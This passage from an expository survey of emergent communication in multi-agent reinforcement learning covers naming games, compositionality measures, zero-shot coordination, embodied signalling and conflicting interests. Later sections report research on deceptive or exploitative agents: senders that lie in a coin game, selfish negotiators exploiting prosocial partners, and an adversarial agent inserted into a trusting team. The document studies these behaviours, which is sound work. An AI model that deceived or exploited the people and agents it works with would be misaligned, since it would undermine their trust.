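Without a penalty on message length, the agents used nearly the maximum length for everything, and the most common objects got the longest messages. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the receiver. Untrained senders did not favour long messages, but even untrained receivers' responses differed more across the long messages of trained senders than across shorter codes. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and senders were not penalized for using them.

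When the researchers penalised the agents for each symbol, the agents used shorter messages for common objects, as in human languages. The penalty also made training slower and less reliable, and when it was high, the agents failed to communicate at all.

### Measuring whether a code is compositional

Researchers have paid particular attention to compositional codes because they expect such codes to extend to new objects. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the usual test is whether agents that have seen blue things and squares, but never a blue square, can refer to one. But this test measures generalisation, and a code might pass it without being compositional.

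Topographic similarity measures how consistently a code gives similar messages to similar objects. For every pair of objects, the researcher counts how many attributes differ and finds the edit distance between the two messages, which is the smallest number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances.

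Suppose that there are four objects and two codes:

| Object | Compositional code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ba |
| Blue square | bb | ab |

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape. The six pairs of objects have these distances:

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, compositional | Edit distance, scrambled |
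|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the compositional code, the distances match exactly, so topographic similarity is 1. For the scrambled code, both columns have a mean of 4/3. The products of the deviations from the mean sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations sum to 4/3 in each column. The correlation is therefore −2/3 ÷ 4/3 = −0.5. Using ranks gives the same result because each column contains only two distinct values.

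Both codes identify all four objects. The score also misses some structure in the scrambled code, whose second symbol still gives the shape. Only the first symbol has no simple meaning, since "a" is used for both the red circle and the blue square.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced positional disentanglement, a measure that detects such structure. For each position in the message, it takes the information the symbol gives about its most closely related attribute, subtracts the information it gives about the second most closely related one, and divides the difference by the symbol's entropy. The score is the average over all positions. The compositional code scores 1, and the scrambled code scores 0.5 because its first position scores 0 and its second scores 1.

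### Generalising without a compositional code

Chaabouni and colleagues used these measures in a reconstruction game. Objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 possible values each. The agents trained on 90% of the combinations and then had to communicate about the rest.

With enough different objects, the agents generalised almost perfectly. The correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new ones was 0.86. This casts doubt on earlier reports that neural networks fail to generalise, because many of those experiments used very few objects, such as the 64 in Kottur and colleagues' study.

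But codes that generalised better were not more compositional. The researchers tested 141 combinations of object and channel settings and found a significant correlation in only four. With three measures and a 1% significance threshold, chance alone could produce about that many. However, most combinations had at most ten runs, too few for a correlation below about 0.8 to count as significant.

In a setting with two attributes of 100 values each, codes that were over 98% accurate on new objects ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity and from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement.

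In one of these codes, for example, each message had three symbols. The third symbol alone identified the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone identified the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol was useless by itself but resolved the remaining doubt about both attributes. Every combination of attributes could get a correct message, although no symbol had a fully fixed meaning.

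Compositional codes were likely to generalise. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new objects. Topographic similarity, the most widely used measure of compositionality, was the weakest predictor of generalisation, and only 11% of codes that scored above 0.5 on it were that accurate.

Whether a compositional code helps also depends on the task. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) reports tasks in which non-compositional codes generalised as well as compositional ones or better, and agents learned them as fast or faster. The four-object example suggests why. If the receiver only had to separate the red circle and blue square from the other two objects, it could read the answer from the first symbol of the scrambled code but would need both symbols of the compositional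 one. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) notes that researchers control the code directly when they make a language by hand, but not when agents invent it.

### Harder games with real images

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) used much larger naming games. The images were 1.4 million varied photographs from ImageNet and 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The receiver chose from up to 1,024 candidates, whereas earlier studies had usually offered fewer than 20. Each message had ten symbols from an alphabet of 20.

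Agents that performed almost equally well in an easy game differed more in a harder one. Those trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7% when they had to choose among 16. When they had to choose among 1,024, they scored 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1%, respectively. Training with 1,024 candidates was unstable at first, and accuracy averaged 76.0%. Average accuracy rose to 98.3% when the researchers added a penalty to keep the sender's policy from changing too quickly.

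Topographic similarity again failed to predict generalisation, with correlations of 0.09 for the varied photographs and 0.08 for the faces. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that the agents may have encoded features that people had not labelled, or used many synonyms. Generalisation correlated more strongly, above 0.90, with how well new receivers could use the messages for other tasks, such as recognising a person or reconstructing a face.

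The codes transferred poorly to a different kind of image. When agents trained on varied photographs had to tell faces apart, their average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.7%. Faces are harder to distinguish, but agents trained on them reached 89.0%. Two pairs of agents whose accuracy differed by only 0.23 percentage points on the original photographs scored 27.9% and 68.5% on faces, so codes that are almost equally successful in training can differ greatly in what they convey.

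### Pressures that change the code

Restricting the agents can make a code more compositional, but only within limits. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* describes work by Cinjon Resnick and colleagues, who found that a channel can be too narrow for a compositional code and a network so large that it memorises objects instead. Narrowing the channel to encourage a compact code also makes learning harder, and can prevent the agents from finding any code. A perfectly compositional code needs only one message per object, but in Chaabouni and colleagues' 2020 experiments with at least 625 objects, the smallest channel that worked allowed on average 5.9 times as many messages as there were objects.

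Letting the receiver respond had mixed effects. In a study by Mitja Nikolaus, described in the same paper, receivers could signal that they had not understood. The agents generalised better, but their codes became less compositional.

The benefit of compositional codes is clearer when new agents have to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) kept trained senders fixed and paired each with new receivers, which tended to learn a code faster the more compositional it was. The correlation reached 0.87 for receivers of the original design, and was 0.71 for smaller receivers and 0.35 for receivers with a different architecture. A code that became compositional by chance could therefore spread more easily among new agents, even if compositionality did not help the original pair.

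Larger populations might be expected to help too, because a sender with many partners cannot rely on the quirks of one. In the 2022 study, Chaabouni and colleagues trained up to 50 senders and 50 receivers, pairing them at random at each step. They compared each population with the best of ten separate pairs, since training ten pairs separately takes about as much computation as training them together. The table shows accuracy on new images:

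| Training | Faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| Best of ten separate pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs, mixed | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs, mixed | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation and voting | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Increasing the population size alone brought no consistent gain. Accuracy improved when senders regularly copied the most successful sender in a small group, and slightly more when receivers voted on the answer.

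However, accuracy alone understates the benefit of mixing. Population scores are averages over many combinations of senders and receivers, so these agents had a code that worked with many partners. Chauhan and Bera's separately trained pairs mostly failed when the researchers mixed them. The best single pair on varied photographs also lost the most accuracy when the researchers added noise to the images (27.8 points, compared with 15.2 for 50 mixed pairs). Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the pair's code was too specialised.

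### What naming games can show about human language

Some researchers use naming games to study how human language developed. In a simulation, they can change one pressure at a time and repeat the process from the start, which is impossible with human history. In the message-length experiment, agents that communicated successfully used short messages for common objects only when long messages were penalized. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a similar result with people, who also preferred longer messages in an artificial language when length took no extra effort. These findings support the view that common words are short partly because speaking takes effort.

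The main objection is that neural networks have different biases from people. Untrained receivers had difficulty distinguishing messages modelled on human languages, so Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that such networks are unlikely to develop human-like codes without special pressures. In experiments with people, larger groups also developed more systematic languages, but larger groups of networks showed no consistent advantage.

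The designer's choices also shape the resulting code. In many games, objects are already divided into attributes such as colour and shape, so the agents do not have to discover these categories. Researchers also add pressures by hand, such as the length penalty or the loss of memory between rounds. Without such guidance, agents often produce codes quite unlike human language. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) points out that the robots in Luc Steels's earlier Talking Heads experiment also developed a language that bore little resemblance to human ones.

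Naming games are most useful for testing claims that a pressure, such as the need to describe new objects, always produces a particular feature of language. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents faced that need but did not develop compositional codes, which is evidence against the claim that it always leads to them. A positive result is weaker evidence about the history of human language, because it shows that a pressure can produce a feature in one kind of learner, but not that the feature arose that way in people.

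### Recent work

Results are still hard to compare. *Emergent Language* found that researchers use terms such as "word" and "symbol" interchangeably and that some measures do not match the concepts they are meant to capture. Only two of the 181 publications it reviewed examined syntax. The number of publications per year peaked at 41 in 2020 and fell to 16 in 2023. *ELCC* (2024) partly solves the comparison problem by collecting messages from many of the main types of system, so researchers no longer have to rerun old code to compare them.

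Newer games test meaning more strictly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a game with a single target cannot show whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle", since either meaning can lead the receiver to the right object. With several targets, the receiver must rank every target above every distractor. If the targets are a blue circle and a blue square, a message that means "blue circle" is not enough. According to the same paper, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman found that agents developed more systematic and compositional codes when a message had to refer to a set of objects.

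*Math Takes Two* (2026) tests whether agents can extend an invented code to quantities they have not encountered, rather than how closely the code matches a grammar chosen in advance. Researchers have also begun to use models already trained on human language. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts such models to develop special ways of describing images, and measures how efficient these descriptions are and how hard they are for outside observers to understand.

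## Communication among agents that also move and act

Agents that move as well as communicate have more to learn than those in a naming game. They must learn when a message is worth sending, and a receiver may need it many steps after it arrives. They may also see where others are going, which can make messages unnecessary. Experiments with moving agents can therefore test whether and when they choose to communicate, which most naming games cannot do because their rules require a message in every round.

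### Naming landmarks on a plane

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents on a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. At each step, an agent could move, direct its gaze, and either stay silent or send one of 20 symbols to all the others. Each agent had a private goal that specified an action, a landmark and the agent that should act. For example, the red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark. The blue agent did not know this, so the red agent had to tell it. All the agents shared one reward.

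The agents developed separate symbols for actions, for landmark colours and, in larger groups, for one another. They had no symbols for anything clear from context, such as the landmark when there was only one. In test worlds, the average reward was −0.39 with messages and −0.92 without (closer to zero is better). Agents without messages went to the middle of the landmarks.

Movement also affected the order of the symbols. In pairs, the sender typically named the action first. The receiver could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks when it received "go", then turn when the colour arrived. This order would not help in a naming game, where the receiver does nothing until the message is complete.

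The designers encouraged the agents to use few symbols. Three agents, three actions and three landmarks allow 27 instructions. A code with one symbol per instruction would need 27 symbols, but a code with separate symbols for agents, actions and landmarks needs only nine. When Mordatch and Abbeel tried a smaller alphabet, training got stuck on codes that merged different concepts. They therefore kept the 20 symbols and rewarded agents for reusing popular ones. Each use of symbol k added

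log [nₖ / (α + n − 1)]

to the reward, where nₖ is the number of times agents have used that symbol, n is the total for all symbols and α is a constant. When n is large, a symbol that accounts for 30% of past use adds about −1.2 and one that accounts for 1% adds about −4.6. Agents used many symbols early in training and then settled on a smaller set. Mordatch and Abbeel also credit the compositional code to training in many different worlds at once.

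The researchers trained the agents using exact gradients of the reward instead of trial and error. They described the physics of the world, including collisions, with smooth functions, so gradients could pass from the reward back through the receiver's movements and the message to the sender. All agents used the same policy and earned an extra reward for predicting one another's goals, which encouraged senders to reveal them. The experiment shows that a compositional code can form among moving agents with this much help, but not that separate learners would find one from reward alone. Physical robots also cannot obtain exact gradients from their surroundings.

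### Signalling by moving

In these experiments, the agents could not see one another. Mordatch and Abbeel then removed the symbols and let the agents observe one another to varying degrees. When the receiver could see the sender's gaze, the sender pointed by looking at the landmark. When the receiver could see only the sender's position, the sender guided it by going to the landmark, although the sender received no direct reward for this. When the receiver could see neither, the sender pushed it to the landmark, which is not communication because it moves the receiver without informing it. Mordatch and Abbeel illustrate these strategies with examples rather than success rates.

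Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021) studied a chase with no message channel in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*. Three pursuers had to catch a faster evader and could see one another's positions. Because untrained pursuers almost never caught the evader, the researchers made the pursuers faster than the evader at first and gradually slowed them down. Early in training, the researchers also gave the pursuers experience of running straight at the evader.

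The trained pursuers could catch the evader while moving at half its speed. Pursuers trained in the same way but unable to see one another failed even at 80% of its speed. They had learned fixed roles, such as always approaching from the left, and could not adjust to their partners. This is good evidence that the pursuers in the first group used one another's positions.

Grupen and colleagues also report that the pursuers exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per step, compared with at most 0.15 for other strategies. This figure is weaker evidence because it measures instantaneous coordination, which can be high when agents merely react to the same thing, here the evader. Even pursuers programmed to ignore their teammates scored slightly higher at low speeds, an effect Grupen and colleagues call "phantom coordination".

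An agent's choice of action can also inform others. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The rules limit the number of hints, but players can learn more by considering why a teammate made a move. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) turns such actions into a learned code. In one version, agents first train with an ordinary message channel with as many symbols as there are information-gathering actions. The method then maps the symbols onto those actions.

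### Giving up a move to ask

Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, tested what happens when communication takes time. A speaker saw a whole maze but could not move. A listener moved through the maze and saw either nothing or only the three cells in front of it. The speaker could send one of four symbols or a null message. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the listener reached the goal within 100 steps. They learned independently, with no shared parameters or gradients.

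The main maze had two junctions on the way to each of four possible goals, and the shortest route took nine steps. In the version with a cost in time, the listener had to stay in place for a step to request a message. The speaker never gave up a move. The researchers compared this arrangement with a free channel and with two kinds of penalty on the speaker:

| Arrangement | Learning the task | Messages |
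|---|---|---|
| Free message at every step | Reliable | One per step |
| Fixed penalty per message | Few pairs succeeded reliably | Fewer, in pairs that learned a working code |
| Penalty that grew during training | Reliable | Slightly fewer than with a free channel |
| Listener gives up a move to ask | Reliable | About 2.06 per episode with a partial view |

With a partial view, two messages are enough for a listener without memory, and listeners mostly asked at the junctions. Listeners that saw nothing needed directions for every move, so they asked about 9.76 times, close to the minimum of nine.

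Asking did not interfere with learning, perhaps because it reduced the agents' return only slightly, and least of all early in training. The discount factor was 0.99, so a lost step reduced the value of reaching the goal by about 1%. An untrained pair rarely reached the goal, so it lost almost nothing by asking. A fixed penalty, by contrast, applied from the first episode, before messages had any benefit, and speakers sent few messages early on. The growing penalty avoided this problem, but by the time it took effect, the agents had a working code and rarely changed it.

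Sending fewer messages did not make travel faster. A listener that asked twice needed 11 steps instead of nine, and in some mazes the listeners took slightly longer than agents that communicated in other ways. Asking is therefore more efficient only if messages are limited or penalized. The comparison also changed who decided when to communicate, since the penalties applied to the speaker but the listener chose when to ask. Penalizing the listener's requests without making it lose a move would separate the two effects.

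Kalinowska and colleagues also tested messages that would be useful later. The speaker sent one to three symbols at the start, and the listener received the same message at every step. One symbol was enough to identify any of the four goals, but even the best pairs with one symbol took 12 steps because they had agreed on symbols for the first turn but not the second. With three symbols, the best pair distinguished all four goals, though learning was slow. Pairs did better when the speaker could send a new message at each step. Listeners usually waited until a junction to request directions, even when they had memory and could have requested them earlier. Credit assignment is probably easier when the receiver can act on a message immediately.

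### Foraging and five properties of language

In Treasure Hunt and in the maze used by Kalinowska and colleagues, one agent has most of the information. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives two agents equal roles. The agents foraged on a five-by-five grid, where each saw only nearby cells and sent the other one of four symbols at every step. They learned from reward alone, without sharing parameters or gradients.

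In the score game, each agent saw the value of only one of two items, and both had to pick up the more valuable item together. In the timing game, the agents had to stand still while two items appeared at different times, then collect them together in order of appearance. They could exchange messages only when they were next to each other, so they had to remember what they had seen and report it later. Agents succeeded in over 95% of episodes in both games.

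Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues claim that the codes had five properties of human language. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others:

| Property | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrariness: symbols have no natural meaning | Two partners used dissimilar codes but succeeded 98.7% of the time | Strong, but expected because the symbols started without meanings |
| Interchangeability: agents understand the messages they send | Success with a copy of itself was 6.5% for agents trained in a pair and 94.4% for agents trained in a group of three | Strong |
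| Displacement: messages refer to things out of sight or in the past | A simple classifier could predict items' positions and times of appearance from messages better than chance | Moderate |
| Cultural transmission: a code passes between agents | In a ring of 15 agents, codes became less similar with distance | Limited |
| Compositionality: messages have meaningful parts | Topographic similarity was about 0.31 in groups of three | Weak |

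The test of interchangeability is the most informative. Two agents that train only with each other can use one code for sending and another for receiving, so that each understands its partner's messages but would not understand its own. Adding a third agent makes this harder because each agent then has to understand several senders. Training each agent with copies of itself as well as with its partner also solved the problem, raising the success rate of agents paired with their own copies to 96.8%.

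For displacement, the classifier is evidence of positive signalling but not of positive listening. However, high success in the timing game suggests that receivers used the information.

In the ring, each agent trained only with its two neighbours and copies of itself. Agents farther apart could still understand each other to some extent, so conventions had spread through intermediaries. But all the agents learned at the same time, so the experiment did not test whether new learners could acquire an established code, a situation closer to how people pass on a language.

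The compositionality score was low and inconsistently related to group size. Among groups that included self-play, it rose with group size, yet a pair had the highest score of all. Topographic similarity is also a poor guide to how well a code generalises, as the naming games showed.

### Separating messages from movement

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also trained agents without messages. An agent that sees an item worth 222 out of 250 can be fairly confident that the other is worth less, so the researchers tested cases in which both items had high scores. Agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Without messages, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they could not see each other and 60% if they could. Seeing a partner thus recovered 20 of the 45 percentage points lost. Some of this gain may have come from agents arriving at an item together rather than from learning its value.

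The agents did much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In the score game, success fell from 96.4% on the original grid to 33.3% on a nine-by-nine one. A single obstacle in the middle of the grid reduced success to 52.8% in the score game and 27.5% in the timing game. The code may have failed, or the agents may have understood each other but been unable to find their way. A naming game doesn't have this ambiguity. Environments where agents move are better for studying when agents communicate and what they do instead, but they make it harder to judge the quality of a code.

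### Why strangers cannot read a code

Like Chauhan and Bera's drone and ground vehicle, agents that communicate well with their own partners often fail with others. The reason is that a message affects the reward only through the receiver's response. Suppose that a sender uses message f(s) in situation s and a receiver responds to message m with action g(m). Now relabel the symbols with any permutation σ. The sender uses σ(f(s)), and the receiver reverses the relabelling before responding:

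g(σ⁻¹(σ(f(s)))) = g(f(s))

The receiver takes the same action as before, so the pair earns the same reward. As with the two signalling systems in the Lewis game, which labelling a pair learns depends on random differences in training.

Five symbols can be matched to five meanings in 5! = 120 ways. If two pairs of agents each choose a matching at random, a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will agree on one symbol on average. When the meanings are equally likely, they will succeed 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Agents usually have less freedom to relabel moves, because swapping "left" and "right" changes where an agent goes.

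Research on zero-shot coordination tries to overcome this problem. As *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains, developers may agree on a learning method but not on details such as random seeds. They train their agents separately, then test them together in cross-play, with no chance to practise first.

### Making independently trained agents agree

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). During training, it randomly relabels the partner's policy in ways that leave the game unchanged, so an agent cannot rely on an arbitrary choice. Suppose two players are rewarded only if they pick the same card, and the reward is 1 for any of four identical cards and 0.9 for a marked card. Players trained together can settle on one of the identical cards and earn 1, but players trained separately who do this match only a quarter of the time,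 for an average of 0.25. With other-play, both learn to choose the marked card and earn 0.9.

Other-play alone cannot give meaning to symbols that carry no penalty, because they are all interchangeable. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, therefore penalized some messages more than others and made some meanings more common. The best code then uses the messages with the lowest penalties for the most common meanings, and pairs of agents trained separately have the same reason to adopt it.

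Their test had five meanings, and the most common occurred 44% of the time. The sender had 17 possible actions. One had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. A receiver that treats the four actions in a group as the same message can understand any sender that follows the cost rule.

Other-play requires knowing which relabellings leave the game unchanged. The QED algorithm discovers them by training several pairs of agents and finding relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's. It then uses these relabellings in other-play and repeats the process until agents from different pairs do as well together as original partners.

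| Training | Success with own partner | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Other-play with the relabellings supplied | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED, all messages free | – | 0.27 |
| QED, all meanings equally common | – | 0.20 |

Always guessing the most common meaning would score 0.44, or 0.20 when all meanings are equally common. QED therefore beat guessing only when both costs and frequencies differed. The method also loses capacity, since 17 actions can convey only five different messages.

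The same idea was harder to apply to physical movement. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020), simulated bodies signalled one of ten meanings by moving their joints, and larger movements generally took more energy. An observer watched some trained senders and then had to understand new ones. It understood them about 61% of the time, but only when the researchers first trained senders to use little energy and then gave the observer each movement's energy value. Without the preliminary training, it understood them about 34% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common meaning.

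Agents that have not trained together can also agree on a code when they meet. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021), a teacher and a student first saw the same three objects one at a time, and the teacher sent a symbol with each. Then only the teacher saw one of the objects, and it had to tell the student which it was. Agents trained in the ordinary way ignored the lesson and relied on a fixed code. They always succeeded with themselves but only 39% of the time with strangers, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

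Cope and Schoots prevented this by randomly relabelling the symbols in every training episode, which raised success with strangers to 96%. Randomly changing 30% of individual messages gave 98% success but required extra training objectives that rewarded agents for following the code taught in that episode. Changing every message reduced success to 49%, because teachers no longer learned to give each object its own symbol. Random relabelling would make symbols useless in an ordinary naming game, but here the agents could connect them with objects that both had seen. However, these agents did not move, and a foraging team might have no opportunity for such a lesson.

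Researchers have recently looked for common ground outside the message channel. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds joint attention to other-play, so that independently trained agents can coordinate by attending to the same thing without sending messages. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for playing cooperative games and improve them by playing with copies of themselves. These agents achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked V2 and Yokai. For Hanabi, the researchers gave the agents shared conventions in ordinary language, like those human players might agree on before a game. This avoids the relabelling problem because the words already have meanings, but it does not show that strangers can agree on symbols that start without meanings.

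## Experiments with agents whose interests conflict

Even agents that have never met benefit from understanding each other if they share a reward. When each agent maximises its own reward, a sender that reveals what it knows may help a rival, and a receiver that acts on messages may be misled. These risks matter in practice because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out, systems such as self-driving cars will meet others whose goals differ from their own.

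Both pressures are at their strongest in a game from *When Less is More* (2025). A sender sees a coin toss and either reports the result truthfully or lies. The receiver then believes the report or disbelieves it. It gains b if it is right about the coin and loses c if it is wrong, while the sender gains only if the receiver is wrong. If the sender lies with probability x, the receiver expects

believing: (1 − x)b − xc  disbelieving: xb − (1 − x)c

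The receiver does equally well by believing a report or assuming the opposite only when the sender lies half the time. If the sender lied less often, the receiver would always believe it, and the sender would do better to lie every time. If the sender lied more often, the receiver would always assume the opposite, and the sender would do better to tell the truth. In equilibrium, the sender therefore lies half the time, and its reports carry no information.

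Most conflicts leave some room for mutual benefit. In *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024), one learner can signal when it has a need and another can respond. The pair learned to communicate only when both had a net gain, the first from signalling and the second from responding.

### Bargaining with binding offers or free symbols

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents negotiated how to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent had a private value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied randomly between four and ten turns because, with a known limit, one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the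 other had to accept.

In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. On the fourth turn, B asked for four peppers and one cherry. If A accepted, B would get items worth 35 and A would get items worth 37. The combined value of 72 is 94% of the maximum possible, 77.

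The agents had two possible channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. The other carried up to six symbols from an alphabet of 11, which had no fixed meaning and were not binding. When the proposal channel was closed, proposals still determined the division, but the other agent had to accept or refuse them without seeing them.

Selfish agents earned reward only for their own items, while "prosocial" agents earned the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the total reward as a fraction of the maximum:

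| Agents | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.81 to 0.95 (middle half of results) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents did no better with free symbols than with no channel. They mostly repeated a single symbol and asked for every item, so the outcome depended on which of them accepted. When they could see each other's proposals, they divided the items fairly evenly. Prosocial agents did best with free symbols, but they had little to gain because they already scored 0.95 without a channel.

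Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from their messages. For prosocial pairs, it predicted B's values correctly 81% of the time and A's 26% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. B had become the sender, and A used B's messages to choose a division. For selfish pairs, the classifier was correct 25% of the time for B and 21% for A.

However, when the agents always had ten turns, selfish pairs scored 0.74 with free symbols and only 0.23 with no channel. So the symbols may have had some effect in that version, perhaps on when the agents accepted, even if they did not reveal what the items were worth.

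The success of visible proposals suggests that binding messages can overcome a conflict of interest. But the proposals also had a fixed meaning from the start, whereas the agents had to invent a meaning for the symbols. Testing a third channel, with non-binding proposals that both agents understood, would show how much of the benefit came from the commitment.

### When agents know whom they are dealing with

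Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents failed to use the symbols partly because they had no memory of earlier games. If the same agents met repeatedly and remembered past games, a misled agent could retaliate, which would give the other a reason to be honest. The researchers did not test this. They cite work by Jacob Crandall and colleagues in which messages helped agents cooperate, but the agents' designers had fixed both the messages and their effect on behaviour.

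One experiment tested whether recognising a partner helps. An agent trained with a community of ten, either one or five of them prosocial and the rest selfish. In some runs, each member had a name tag. The agent learned to tell prosocial members from selfish ones by how they bargained, but a selfish agent used this knowledge to take more. With only one prosocial member and visible proposals, the selfish agent's score against that member rose from 0.81 to 0.96 of the maximum when it moved first, and from 0.76 to 0.95 when it moved second.

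Name tags did not encourage communication either. A community used the symbols to share information in only one setting, where a prosocial agent had five prosocial partners and there were no tags. Cao and colleagues suggest that agents with tags could identify prosocial partners without reading their messages. Reputation probably requires more than identification, because an agent must also expect that lying will hurt it later.

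### Adjusting the degree of conflict

Cao and colleagues' agents were either fully selfish or fully prosocial. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) instead varied the conflict between selfish agents in seven steps. A sender and a receiver have targets b degrees apart on a circle. The sender sends a message about its target, and the receiver chooses a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target, measured the shorter way round. When b is 0, the agents' losses are always equal, so their interests align fully. When b is 180, their losses always add up to 180 degrees, so one can gain only at the other's expense.

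Without information, the receiver can only guess, and both agents lose 90 degrees on average. If the receiver learns the sender's target exactly, it can work out its own target and go there, so its loss is 0 and the sender's is b. The agents would share the loss equally if the receiver stopped halfway between the targets.

| Distance between targets | Sender's loss if the receiver learns everything | Each agent's loss at the halfway point | Each agent's loss without messages |
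|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 90° |
| 30° | 30° | 15° | 90° |
| 60° | 60° | 30° | 90° |
| 90° | 90° | 45° | 90° |
| 120° | 120° | 60° | 90° |
| 150° | 150° | 75° | 90° |
| 180° | 180° | 90° | 90° |

Agents trained with standard algorithms did communicate when their interests partly conflicted. They passed on less information as the conflict grew, and almost none at 120 degrees or more. The table shows a possible explanation. Below 90 degrees, the sender gains from informing the receiver even if the receiver then acts entirely in its own interest. At 120 degrees, both would still do better at the halfway point than without messages, but the receiver has no incentive to choose that point. Once it knows where its target is, it does better by choosing the target itself, which leaves the sender worse off than if it had sent no message.

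This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general result that greater conflict allows less communication. In their game, though, the intervals of a stable code grow steadily longer. On a circle, every interval would have to be longer than the one before it, all the way round, which is impossible. So no code made of intervals is stable on the circle for any distance strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, yet the trained agents shared information at moderate distances.

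A likely reason is that learners adjust gradually instead of switching at once to their best response. At 60 degrees, a sender can gain by shifting its reports if the receiver trusts them, and the receiver can then gain by correcting for the shift. If each keeps adapting to the other, the code may rotate while remaining informative.

Cao and colleagues had suggested trying agents that anticipate how their behaviour will change what the other agent learns. Such an agent might report honestly to keep the receiver's trust. The circle experiments used standard learners, so they did not test this idea.

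### Competitors that stay silent

A sender that cannot gain by informing others can send meaningless messages or, if the channel allows it, none at all. To see when agents would use IC3Net's gate to stay silent, Singh and colleagues trained predators to search a grid for a stationary prey under three reward rules. In all three, a predator lost 0.05 per step until it reached the prey. From then on, with n predators at the prey, it earned the following at each step:

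| Setting | Reward per step | With one predator | With two predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 × n | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.05 / n | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Cooperative predators kept their communication gates open almost all the time. Competitive predators rarely communicated, and only before reaching the prey. Sharing information before then can speed up everyone's search, but a predator that has reached the prey loses half its reward when a second one joins it. In the mixed setting, where the arrival of others doesn't affect a predator's reward, the agents communicated some of the time and also stopped once they reached the prey.

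The prey was also a learning agent. It could not move, but it had the same kind of gate and earned 0.05 per step until a predator found it. It learned to stay silent under all three rules, but took longest in the cooperative setting. There it sent messages at first because it shared its network parameters with predators that were learning to communicate constantly.

These agents had little opportunity to lie, because an IC3Net message is the agent's hidden state and all the agents share parameters, which makes it hard for one agent to learn a separate, misleading code. The experiment shows that competitors learn to withhold information when silence is the main alternative to disclosure, but not whether they would choose silence if they could also deceive.

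### A self-interested agent in a trusting team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team whose members exchanged continuous messages with their neighbours. They then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximise only its own reward, keeping the rest of the team fixed while it learned. Finally, they resumed training the team.

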